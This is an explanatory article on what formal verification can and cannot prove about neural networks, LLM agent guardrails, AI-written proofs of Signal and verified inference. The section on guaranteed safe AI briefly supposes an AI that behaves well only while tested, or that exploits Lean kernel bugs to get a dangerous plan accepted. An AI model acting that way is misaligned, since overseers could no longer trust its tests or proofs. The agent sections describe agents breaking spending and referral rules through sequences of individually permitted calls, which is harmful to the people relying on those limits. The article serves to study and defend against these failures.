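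A verifier can avoid searching for the worst order by using a looser bound. The rounding error from adding n numbers in any order is at most about (n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where u is about 0.00000006 in single precision. For 1,000 numbers of size 1, that allows an error of about 0.06, which later layers can magnify. The actual error is usually much smaller, so a verifier that allowed for the full bound everywhere would fail to prove many true properties. The formula also doesn't apply to methods such as Winograd's, which compute different intermediate sums. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers state which implementations their verifier's results cover.

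**Safety margins** are easier to add. An engineer might verify robustness for ε = 0.1 and claim it only for 0.09999, or require the correct class to lead by a minimum amount. A margin helps when a network's rounding errors are small, but Jia and Rinard stress that a margin alone guarantees nothing. A network can amplify a tiny numerical difference into a large difference in scores, so no fixed margin is safe for every network. To give a guarantee, the margin must exceed a proven bound on the error, as in the argument about quantisation.

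**Proof certificates** address errors in the verifier by having it produce, along with its verdict, a proof that a separate program can check. A checker with its own correct definition of average pooling could have rejected the false claims from auto_LiRPA. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the existing method is tied to a particular verifier and can't test most others. The competition's organisers describe mandatory certificates as a long-term goal. If the checker treats the network as a function on real numbers, even a perfect certificate doesn't cover the arithmetic used in deployment.

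**Verifying integer arithmetic** removes the dependence on the order of additions, because integer addition is exact unless the result overflows. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of 131,071 such products without overflowing. A verifier can check that no layer overflows and then reason about the same integers that the chip computes. It must also model how the network rescales and rounds numbers between layers, and any operations that remain in floating point.

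The extreme case is a binarised network, whose weights or neuron outputs can only be −1 or 1. Jia and Rinard describe existing verification methods for such networks as sound and complete, although in 2020 researchers had studied quantised networks much less than real-valued ones. The restriction may reduce accuracy. Among the competition's traffic-sign classifiers, one with only binary parameters recognised 81.5% of German signs, compared with 96.5% for one that also had some real-valued parameters. The binary network also received smaller images, so its parameters may explain only part of the difference.

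## From a verified component to the behaviour of the whole system

Proofs about the parts of a system do not automatically combine into a proof about the whole. A part may meet its requirement only if the other parts behave in a certain way. For example, the Wi-Fi encryption was secure only as long as no packet number repeated. Other requirements concern something that no part controls alone, such as the distance between two aircraft or the total an AI agent spends in a day.

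### Assumptions and guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a long-established way to combine such proofs. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits it to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each component has an assumption about its environment and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does.

Suppose a controller switches off a heater when a sensor reads 90 degrees. Its designers have proved that the water is no hotter than 92 degrees at that moment, assuming the sensor's error is at most 2 degrees. But the sensor's makers have proved only that its error is at most 5 degrees, so the water could reach 95. Both proofs are correct, but the sensor's guarantee does not imply the assumption used in the controller's proof.

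*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that any system that contains component M and satisfies A also satisfies P. For two components, M₁ and M₂, the simplest rule has two premises:

- M₁ satisfies P when combined with anything that behaves as A allows.
- A allows every behaviour of M₂.

It follows that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves this for communicating programs by contradiction. If some run of the combined system violated P, M₂'s part of that run would be a behaviour that A allows. M₁ combined with A could then produce the same violation, which the first premise rules out. The rule is also complete, because M₂ can always serve as A. That choice saves no work, so the hard part is finding an A that is simpler than M₂ but still strong enough for the first premise to hold.

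The rule does not support circular reasoning, in which each component's guarantee relies on the other's. Suppose one component copies y to x and another copies x back to y. Each guarantees that its output stays at 0 as long as its input does. If copying is instantaneous, both guarantees hold even when x and y are always 1, so together they do not establish that either variable stays at 0.

The circular argument also requires each guarantee to hold at the start and to last at least one step longer than the assumption behind it. Copiers that start at 0 and take one step to copy meet this condition, because if neither output has been 1 up to step n, neither can be 1 at step n + 1. The argument doesn't work for liveness. Each copier also guarantees that its output eventually becomes 1 if its input does, but both outputs can stay at 0 forever.

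### Ten properties of an aircraft's neural networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, and researchers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network receives the distance and direction to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It selects which network to run based on the previous advisory and how soon the two aircraft will lose their vertical separation.

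Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a solver for networks of this kind and used it to check ten properties:

| Property | Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst option | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
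| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching | Some turn | Proved for 42 networks |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows | Some turn | Proved for 42 networks |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | Four specific regions | One specific advisory in each | Proved, one network each |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out on its one network |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for its one network |

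The counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 was a real mismatch with the table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

Property 3 comes closest to collision avoidance, but it covers only about one part in 40 million of a network's input space. The intruder must be almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and flying at 960 feet per second or more, while the aircraft with the system flies at 980 or more. They are then less than a second from meeting, and in that time even a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. The property also allows a turn in either direction, including the wrong one.

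Katz and colleagues left for future work the question of whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions, and they did not claim to have proved that the system avoids them.

### Two aircraft in a closed loop

Answering that question requires a model of the aircraft as well as the networks, because each advisory changes the next input. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this closed loop under favourable assumptions. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The aircraft using the system also keeps a constant speed, has perfect sensors and follows each advisory exactly and immediately. It turns at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one, and receives a new advisory every second. A violation is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft have no vertical separation and are less than 500 feet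 apart horizontally.

Their method starts from the violations and works backwards:

1. Divide all the near-collision states into small cells by position, speed, heading and previous advisory.
2. For each cell, compute exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier.
3. Round those states to a grid, run the network on each grid point, and discard the states in which it would have given different advice.
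4. Repeat until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If no states remain for any cell, the system that uses rounded inputs is safe. If a path reaches the starting distance, the rounded system has an unsafe encounter, which Bak and Tran replayed without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and tried again. They proved that this process ends either with a proof for the rounded system or with an unsafe encounter in the original one.

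With the coarsest grid, which had 1,267,200 cells, the search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that was also unsafe in the original system. In one encounter, the network issued a turn advisory as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away. In another, the intruder came from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its path when a turn advisory sent it back. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one a few seconds before the collision. The switch came just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite extremes of the network's input.

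None of these encounters contradicts a property that Katz and colleagues had proved. They violate the requirement to keep the aircraft apart, which is the system's purpose but was not among the ten properties. The neural networks came from an early prototype, so the encounters do not show that the original table or a later version has the same fault. The favourable assumptions do not weaken the finding much, since a real intruder may well fly straight.

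Testing would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average, mostly between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the vertical separation was shrinking to zero, the average was 0.07, or about one near collision in 20 million encounters. The simulations sampled all speeds and directions equally, so these are not accident rates for real traffic.

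Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but it covers only the system with rounded inputs. Adding the same rounding to the real controller would make the proof apply to it. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, but two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

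Other researchers had proved the safety of a similar but simpler system, in which the networks were smaller and each aircraft flew at a fixed speed. That analysis took 227 hours of processor time, but the method can also account for sensor errors and pilot delay. Others had verified the closed loop of the original 45 networks, but only for small sets of starting positions.

Proofs about single outputs have since become routine. The 186 ACAS Xu problems that three tools settled in the 2026 competition come from the same ten properties, with the first four applied to all 45 networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites the success with ACAS Xu as a sign that the technique could verify real-world networks. The competition results support this claim for single outputs, but they are not evidence about the unsafe encounters.

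### Robust at a point, robust everywhere, and right

Katz and colleagues also checked one ACAS Xu network for local robustness around five arbitrary inputs. When each input value could change by up to 0.025, the advice stayed the same around all five. At 0.05, it stayed the same around only three.

Such results establish very little about the rest of the input space. Suppose a network has five inputs, each scaled to a range of width 1. A proof for changes of up to 0.025 covers a box 0.05 wide in each dimension, so covering the whole space would take 20⁵ = 3.2 million such proofs. For a small image of 784 pixels, the number would be 20⁷⁸⁴.

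Some of those proofs would have to fail. If a network labels one input A and another B, the label must change somewhere on the way from one to the other, and two inputs on either side of that point can be as close together as you like. If every point between two inputs is also a possible input, only a network that always gives the same answer can keep its label under small changes everywhere.

For this reason, global robustness has to be a different property. Katz and colleagues define it as standard robustness around every possible input, where standard robustness limits how far the scores can move. The label can still change where two scores are nearly equal. Checking global robustness requires two copies of the network, as in the test for information leaks, and a search over all inputs at once. They could prove it only for small networks.

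A robust network can also be incorrect. A network that answers "clear of conflict" to every input is robust, but it never prevents a collision. Katz and colleagues define robustness by comparing the network's answers only with one another. The formula for image classifiers specifies the correct class, so a pass also confirms that the network labels the original image correctly, but someone still has to judge whether all the altered images should have the same label. When an intruder is almost straight ahead, a small shift from left to right may reverse the best turn, and a network that gave the same advice for both positions would be robust but wrong about one of them.

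### A limit on each transfer and a limit on the total

The same gap between one output and a whole course of events exists for agents built on language models. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a function, such as one that sends an email or transfers money. Ordinary software can check every call before executing it, so a developer can prove properties of the checker without analysing the language model.

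Suppose a developer proves that the checker never executes a transfer above 1,000. The company also limits total transfers to 5,000 a day. The agent makes six transfers of 900 in one day, and the checker passes each one. The total is 5,400, so the agent has broken the daily limit even though the proof is correct.

A second rule could allow at most five transfers a day, which would keep the total from exceeding 5 × 1,000 = 5,000, but it would also block a sixth transfer even if the amount were only 10. A better checker keeps a running total s, starting at 0, and executes a transfer of amount a only if s + a ≤ 5,000. No transfer can then take s above 5,000, so the limit holds however many transfers the agent attempts.

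This proof assumes that all transfers go through the checker, that every agent and session uses the same total, and that the checker finishes one request before it considers the next. Otherwise, if s is 4,100 and two requests for 800 arrive together, each may appear to bring the total to 4,900, but together they bring it to 5,700.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Compositional Policy Violations*, where three purchases of $90 each meet a limit of $100 per purchase but together exceed a daily limit of $250. In another of their examples, an insurer must refer a customer to a manager if the customer's recent losses exceed $250,000. The first document shows $210,000, so the check passes. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but no step repeats the check.

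Their most subtle example concerns a rule that an application with three or more problems must go to a more senior reviewer. An application starts with four. One step corrects an address, another merges what looks like a duplicate claim, and a third classifies a discrepancy as minor. One problem remains, so nobody refers the application, even though every step stayed within its permissions. Checking each step more accurately would not help, because the violation comes from the steps' combined effect. The examples are invented, so they show how such violations can arise but not how common they are.

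### Actions, plans and trajectories

A developer can check an agent's single actions, its plan, or its trajectory (everything that happens as it carries out the plan). In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents for household robots. They first asked language models to translate safety rules into logical formulas, such as "if the stove is on, it must eventually be off". They then checked the models' plans against the rules, and finally ran the agents in a simulator and checked the trajectories.

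| Model | Correct formulas | Safe plans | Safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% |

The large drop from plans to trajectories does not measure how often safe plans led to violations, because the plans were for a simulator called VirtualHome, while the trajectories come from different tasks in AI2-THOR, which represents objects' positions in more detail. The ranking of the models is more informative. GPT-5.5 came fourth for formulas and plans but first for trajectories, so the ranking did not carry over from plans to trajectories.

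Some violations cannot appear in a plan because they depend on details the plan leaves out. For example, "Put the phone on the counter" is harmless unless the phone ends up beside water, and the plan does not specify where on the counter it goes. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the unsafe behaviour to such missing details and to movement controllers with no safety checks of their own.

Passing the trajectory check does not prove that the rules will always hold either. SENTINEL samples five runs per task, combines them into a tree of possible courses of events, and checks the rules on that tree. Zhan and colleagues state that this gives no formal guarantee, since a sixth run could go differently. The check still worked much better than asking a language model to judge the trajectories. The model recognised 95% of the safe trajectories, but for nearly 83% of the unsafe ones it either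 missed the danger or identified the wrong part as unsafe.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measurement of how often a pass at one level precedes a violation at the next. It comp

ares several guardrails, programs that check an agent's actions as it works, on customer-service agents. With openly available language models, agents followed the policy 82% of the time under a guardrail called AgentSpec and 74% under one called DynaGuard. In the remaining 18% and 26% of cases, the guardrail let the agent's actions through but the agent still broke the policy. These figures include ordinary mistakes about single actions, so they overstate how often the sequence of actions alone caused the violation.

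### Enforcing rules over a whole sequence

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C to check sequences of tool calls. It keeps a record of every call and its result. When the agent proposes another call, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses a solver to check whether the extended record still satisfies the rules. If it doesn't, the language model has to propose something else.

One rule forbids the agent from looking up an order until it has identified the customer and confirmed that the order belongs to that person. Without guardrails, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 followed it 83.7% of the time. With Agent-C, both reached 100% and completed more tasks.

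The design should produce a score of 100%, because no call that breaks a rule can run. The guarantee covers the rules as the developer wrote them, and it depends on the functions that supply facts such as who owns an order. It also works much better for safety than for liveness. A rule may require the agent to close every file it opens, but Agent-C can't make the language model close them. If the model stops before closing a file, the session ends with an error and the file stays open.

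*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks a tool call if it would leave no acceptable way to finish the task. The system treats the task as a game against the environment, in which the agent needs a way to succeed whatever results its tools return.

In the transfer example, suppose the agent has made four optional transfers of 900 and must still pay a bill of 900. A fifth optional transfer would bring the total to 4,500, which is within the limit, but paying the bill would then exceed it. A checker that considers only past transfers and the proposed one would allow the fifth transfer, while one that also accounts for the unpaid bill would block it.

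MENTOR also reminds the agent of unfinished duties and prevents it from stopping while any remain, up to a set number of calls. Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded in all five attempts at a task. For GPT-5.4 mini, this rate rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose only from 23% to 26% on retail tasks.

These results are far below 100%, even though the component that decides whether to block a call follows fixed rules. A language model translates the company's manual into those rules, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the translation may be wrong. Another language model interprets tool results written in ordinary language, so it can give the checker false information.

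Anand and colleagues also found that the evaluator of an existing benchmark, SOP-Bench, ignored what the agent entered into each tool. Although the evaluator covered the whole sequence, it could accept a trajectory with the right tools but the wrong inputs.

A checker also needs a complete record. The checker proposed in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) returns "unknown" if the record is incomplete, which is safer than returning a pass when transfers are missing from the record.

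But even a full record of the agent's actions may omit information needed to tell whether they broke a policy. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied actions that appeared appropriate and had the user's approval but broke a policy because of information the agent never saw. Their checker, which could consult that information, reached 93% accuracy under favourable conditions.

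Some requirements cannot be written as exact rules. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system whose rules depend on what an agent has already done and seen. For instance, a rule can allow the agent to send money only to people who appear in the past week's transactions, and only in the amounts listed there. But no such rule can determine whether a summary the agent emails is faithful to the original document.

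## What a claim that an AI system is formally verified can mean

"Formally verified AI" can mean that an AI system wrote a proof about ordinary software. It can also mean that somebody proved a property of the software around an AI model, such as the program that checks an agent's transfers, or a property of the model's own behavior. Headlines rarely make clear which kind of proof is involved, and a proof of one kind doesn't establish either of the others.

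### AI-written proofs about Signal

The Signal Protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation, and presented AlphaProof Code, the system of AI agents that wrote them. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on a Gemini model then wrote the proofs in Lean and marked about 1% of the code for people to recheck. The work took four weeks.

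The proofs concern compiled machine code for 64-bit Arm processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents first wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, its memory and the way Linux runs a program. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the protocol's design, and another 5.3 million connect the design to the instructions in the binary. People still have to trust the specifications and the description of the machine, which total about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the length of the proofs, according to Libnanews' *Signal*.

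The theorems cover how two people set up a connection and how their devices keep changing keys during a conversation. The properties include confidentiality, authentication and some protection after an attacker has temporarily compromised a device. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* points out that the proofs don't cover group chats or the rest of the app. The researchers also assumed that certain cryptographic functions are secure and did not check their code. The libcrux fault that caused decryption failures in a component of Signal was in this kind of low-level code.

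DeepMind also put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the protocol could not be verified while they were present, which by itself might only mean that the agents failed to find a proof. ETV Bharat makes the stronger claim that the agents produced a machine-checked proof that each altered version was insecure. That shows the specifications are strict enough to exclude those two bugs, though two is a small number for such a test.

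The theorems are about one compiled version of libsignal on a modelled machine. An app that contains different machine code needs its own proof, or an argument that the difference doesn't matter. Tom's Hardware nevertheless summarises the result as "meaning Signal is safe", and ETV Bharat's headline extends it to WhatsApp.

None of this is evidence about the AI that wrote the proofs, because Lean would have accepted the same text from a person. Rocq would likewise have accepted Claude's proofs about open-source libraries from anyone. The AI's involvement matters more for the specifications, because Lean can't check whether they express what Signal's users need. In Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, DeepMind's Swarat Chaudhuri objects to AI writing both the goals and the proofs, and so sitting exams that it has set for itself. The faulty programs that passed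 against specifications copied from their own code show that his concern is justified.

### A verified protocol around a language model

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in the same month, is a verified system that has an AI model inside it. Somebody who pays for a particular language model can't tell from the reply whether the provider used that model or a cheaper one. FlashProve lets the provider prove it in three steps:

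1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. For each request, the provider's prover program generates a cryptographic proof that the committed weights, applied to this prompt, give this output.
3. The customer's verifier program checks the proof against the fingerprint, without needing the weights.

Anthropic and its academic partners tested this on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. Generating a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word pieces a language model reads and writes) takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model normally. Checking the proof takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

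There are two different checks. The researchers used Lean once, to prove three theorems about the protocol: an honest provider can always convince the verifier, a dishonest one almost never can, and the provider's proofs reveal nothing about the weights. The cryptographic verifier then checks every request separately. Cryptography can't strengthen "almost never" to "never", because a cheat always has a tiny chance of guessing correctly and the argument assumes that nobody can break the hash function.

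The Lean theorems don't cover the program most people would run. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the release contains a slow verifier written in Lean, which accepts only statements that the theorem covers, and a fast one written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always will. Anthropic also doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. A customer with a lot at stake could run the slow verifier instead of relying on the C++ code.

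The prover is unverified too. If a bug makes it produce a false proof, a correct verifier will reject the proof. But a bug could still leak the weights, since keeping them secret depends on what the prover sends out. The prover's running time might also leak information, as the password function's did. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not address this risk in the current version.

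### The model in the proof and the model in service

FlashProve proves statements about an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, because floating-point results depend on the order of additions. The highest-scoring next token differed between the integer and floating-point versions at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. These are Anthropic's figures, as given in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system.

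Small differences add up over a reply. If the versions disagreed independently at 6.8% of positions, the probability that they would agree on every token of a 100-token reply would be 0.932¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0009. This fits Ticong's report in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched the integer model's top choice throughout. An honest provider who served the model in the usual way would therefore fail an exact check.

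One solution is to serve the integer version. Solberg's system does this with models from the Qwen family, and it also proves that the provider chose each token by the promised rule, including any randomness, and did not cut the reply short. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts replies that were cut short. The integer version is somewhat less accurate than the original. On one model, Solberg's integer version chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and a standard measure of its prediction error was 8.3% worse. On two other models, scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the originals' scores.

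Exact proofs of this kind also rely on a weaker check to establish a stronger property. The proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a prime p. When p is 7, the false claim 3 × 4 = 5 passes because 12 and 5 both leave remainder 5. Equal remainders do imply equal numbers if a separate proof shows that both sides lie between 0 and p − 1, so Solberg proves such bounds for every step of the calculation. He also tested his verifier on forgeries that would have passed with slightly looser bounds, including one that changed every token a small model generated, and it rejected them.

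Another option is to accept approximate matches. FlashProve has an optional policy that scores every token of a stored reply and tolerates limited deviations, but passing it doesn't establish how the provider produced the text. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to any use of integer versions because providers don't run them. His design, which has no connection with Anthropic, records the ordinary floating-point computation and proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct within a rounding tolerance.

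If a fraction σ of the computation is bad and the verifier samples k pieces, the chance that every sampled piece is good is (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, that chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song allows for a provider who tries 2⁶⁴ times to get a sample with no bad pieces, which raises the chance to about 2⁻⁴¹. If σ is 0.1, the verifier needs 691 samples for the same protection.

Song's check offers no protection when the share of replaced tokens is below its threshold. He acknowledges that at the default of 0.5, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. FlashProve's check establishes an exact result, but about a function that providers don't normally serve. Song's check covers the computation they do perform, but much more loosely, and neither result implies the other.

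Even an exact match identifies only the weights behind the fingerprint. Ticong notes that the customer has to get the fingerprint from a trustworthy source, since a provider could publish the fingerprint of a cheap model under an expensive model's name. FlashProve's default policy also checks only one token per request, so the customer has to know which part of a reply a proof covers. A proof that the committed model produced a reply is valid even if the reply gives dangerous advice.

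FlashProve can still help with safety indirectly. If outside evaluators test a model and record its fingerprint, a proof can show that a later reply came from the weights they tested. Their findings then apply to the model in service, to the extent that they generalize to situations the evaluators didn't test.

### Proofs about the model itself

A proof that a classifier's label stays the same near one image is a proof about an AI model's behaviour, as are the single-output results for ACAS Xu. No comparable result exists for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick, although FlashProve handles all 400 billion of its parameters.

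A FlashProve proof covers one prompt. A developer who wanted to prove that the model never reveals a certain password would have to cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵¹²⁰ possible prompts of 1,024 tokens, so a verifier would have to check enormous sets of them at once. Neural network verifiers do this with images, but the model would be far larger than any network in the 2026 competition.

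Hatfield-Dodds argued in 2024 that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools to handle usefully, and the competition gives no reason to disagree. He also considers conclusions completely irrelevant if they treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. That is too strong, since a large enough proven margin can cover rounding errors, but nobody has proved such a margin for a large model.

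Developers can avoid the problem by treating the model as unpredictable. *PerMIT* (2026) describes software that controls what an AI agent stores in its long-term memory, with Lean proofs that hold whatever strategy the agent uses. The proofs therefore do not require analyzing the language model and would still hold if it were replaced. They can establish only what the surrounding software can enforce, so they belong with the proofs about software around a model.

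### A form for stating the claim

A reader can work out what a pass establishes if the claim specifies the exact artifact and version, the property, the model, the assumptions and bounds, the tool, and the trusted base. A final "not checked" item lists related properties and parts of the system that a reader might expect the proof to cover.

The last item is worth including even though a careful reader could infer much of it from the others. Most readers of a summary will not make that effort, and the developer knows best what the proof left out.

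The table applies the form to three claims. The robustness certificate is an invented but typical example. ADIC is a product of the GhostDrift Mathematical Institute, a Japanese company that announced a Lean proof for it in May 2026.

| | FlashProve, for one request | Robustness certificate | ADIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact and version | Version 0.16.0, with the fingerprint of a 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick | A digit classifier, with a fingerprint of its weights | The part that verifies replays; no version in the announcement |
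| Property | One token is the model's top choice after the given text | The label stays "7" | Every certificate it accepts is valid by ADIC's definition |
| Model | An integer version of the network | A function on real numbers | The verifier as Lean defines it |
| Assumptions and bounds | At most 1,024 tokens; a secure hash function; a genuine fingerprint | Every pixel stays within 0.1 of its value in one image | None in the announcement |
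| Tool | The C++ verifier, and Lean for the protocol | MIPVerify with Gurobi | Lean 4 |
| Trusted base | The C++ code, its compiler and the computer; Lean's kernel for the theorems | Both programs and their arithmetic | Lean's kernel, the definition of "valid" and the code that runs the verifier |
| Not checked | Agreement with ordinary inference, other tokens, accuracy, safety | Other images, rounding on the deployed chip, use of the label | Whether the record is true and the decision was good |

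ADIC is a product that records an AI system's decisions as certificates that an outsider can replay. GhostDrift (2026) announced a theorem, verifierBool_sound, which establishes that any certificate the verifier accepts is semantically valid. The press release doesn't define "semantically valid". In it, GhostDrift also claims that companies can turn "AI governance claims" into evidence that others can check, and calls this "a formally verified property in Lean 4". The theorem is much narrower, since even a verifier that rejected every certificate would satisfy it.

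GhostDrift's first intended use is transporting medicines that must stay cold. Suppose an AI system accepts a shipment because the recorded temperature never rose above 8 degrees. If the sensor was broken, or somebody altered its readings before ADIC received them, the certificate may replay perfectly even though the medicine is spoiled. A sound replay checker stops a company from passing off an invalid record as a valid one, but it is no evidence that the AI system decides well.

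PerMIT reports its proofs better. An appendix gives the exact versions of Lean and its mathematical library, names the single-user theorems, and states that the proofs do not cover the part of the system that connects many users or the probability estimates. The supplement lists ten modelling differences. Song labels the individual claims in his paper as checked by Lean, proved on paper, assumed, measured, estimated or still open. Such labels would improve the form, because a single line can mix claims with different kinds of support. In FlashProve's case, Lean supports the soundness of the protocol, but only tests support the C++ verifier's agreement with it.

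### What existing standards ask for

Three standards require parts of this information. One is DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. For a proof to count towards certification, the developer must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify that the method is sound, and describe and justify all assumptions, such as those about the target computer or the range of the data. If a proof about source code is meant to replace tests of the compiled program, the developer must also show that compilation preserves the proved property. Some testing on the real hardware is still required.

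The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The developer writes a Security Target, which identifies the product and version, the threats, the security requirements and the assumptions about the operating environment. The highest of the seven assurance levels, EAL7, is titled "formally verified design and tested", where "formally verified" describes the design. EAL7 requires formal descriptions of the security policy and the high-level design, but not a formal proof that the code matches them. DeepMind's work on libsignal goes further in this respect.

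ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It specifies a robustness property by its domain, the set of inputs the claim covers, and by a criterion such as stability, which concerns how far the output may change across that domain. The statement "this network is robust" omits both the domain and the criterion.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

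Some researchers want to prove far more than any of these results, namely that an AI system will not cause serious harm in the world. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues set out a framework for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable.
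- A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the risk of a violation stays below a stated limit.

These are the M, P and verifier of any other pass, except that M now includes part of the physical world.

The best argument for the proposal is that it doesn't require anyone to trust or understand the AI. Tests cover only some situations, and a capable system might behave well only while people are testing it. Under the proposal, an AI system could submit each plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a simple checker would reject any plan without a valid proof. People would have to examine the world model, the specification and the checker, but not the AI's billions of weights. Even when a proof is extremely difficult to find, checking it is routine, so an untrusted AI can do the search.

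The Signal project is evidence for this division of labour, because agents wrote 6.5 million lines that nobody had to take on trust. But an AI system could exploit one of the bugs in Lean's kernel to get a dangerous plan accepted.

In 2024 the British research agency ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop tools for this approach. Commercial work has concentrated on software, which is more tractable. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote both the proposal and the ACAS Xu paper, now helps run a company that aims to verify software with AI and Lean. In the *New York Times*, Metz names several other companies with the same aim. He adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

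### How far a world model can support a proof

A short calculation shows how much depends on whether the world model matches the world, which is Hatfield-Dodds's main objection. Let W be the set of worlds that the model allows, and suppose the verifier has proved that the chance of harm is at most δ in every one of them. If the real world belongs to W, the risk is at most δ. If there is a chance η that it doesn't, then all we know is that

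risk ≤ δ + η

If δ is one in a million and η is one in a hundred, the total can be as high as about one in a hundred. A better verifier can reduce δ, but not η, which depends on how well people understand the world.

Supporters can reply that engineers may choose a cautious model that allows more than the real world does. The theorem about over-approximation then applies without an accurate prediction. But a very cautious model can make the property unprovable. If a model of traffic lets every other car do anything at any moment, no self-driving car can avoid all collisions, so the proof fails. Supporters also propose monitoring the system and switching to a simple backup when events depart from the model, which helps if the monitor detects the departure before the harm occurs.

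The dispute is clearest for machines that synthesise DNA. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should have to prove that their products are safe. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The available simulations support his view. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple bacterial cell. A human body has about 36 trillion far more complicated cells, and some infections take years to do their damage. A proof would also need data about the body's initial state, and a 2024 map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

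But this objection applies to the most ambitious version of the idea. Supporters have also suggested DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. This property requires no model of the body, because software can compare each requested sequence with a fixed list, and engineers could verify such a program today. The property is useful but falls well short of safety, because the list omits pathogens that nobody has yet identified, and a customer could order harmless-looking fragments from two machines and join them into a pathogen.

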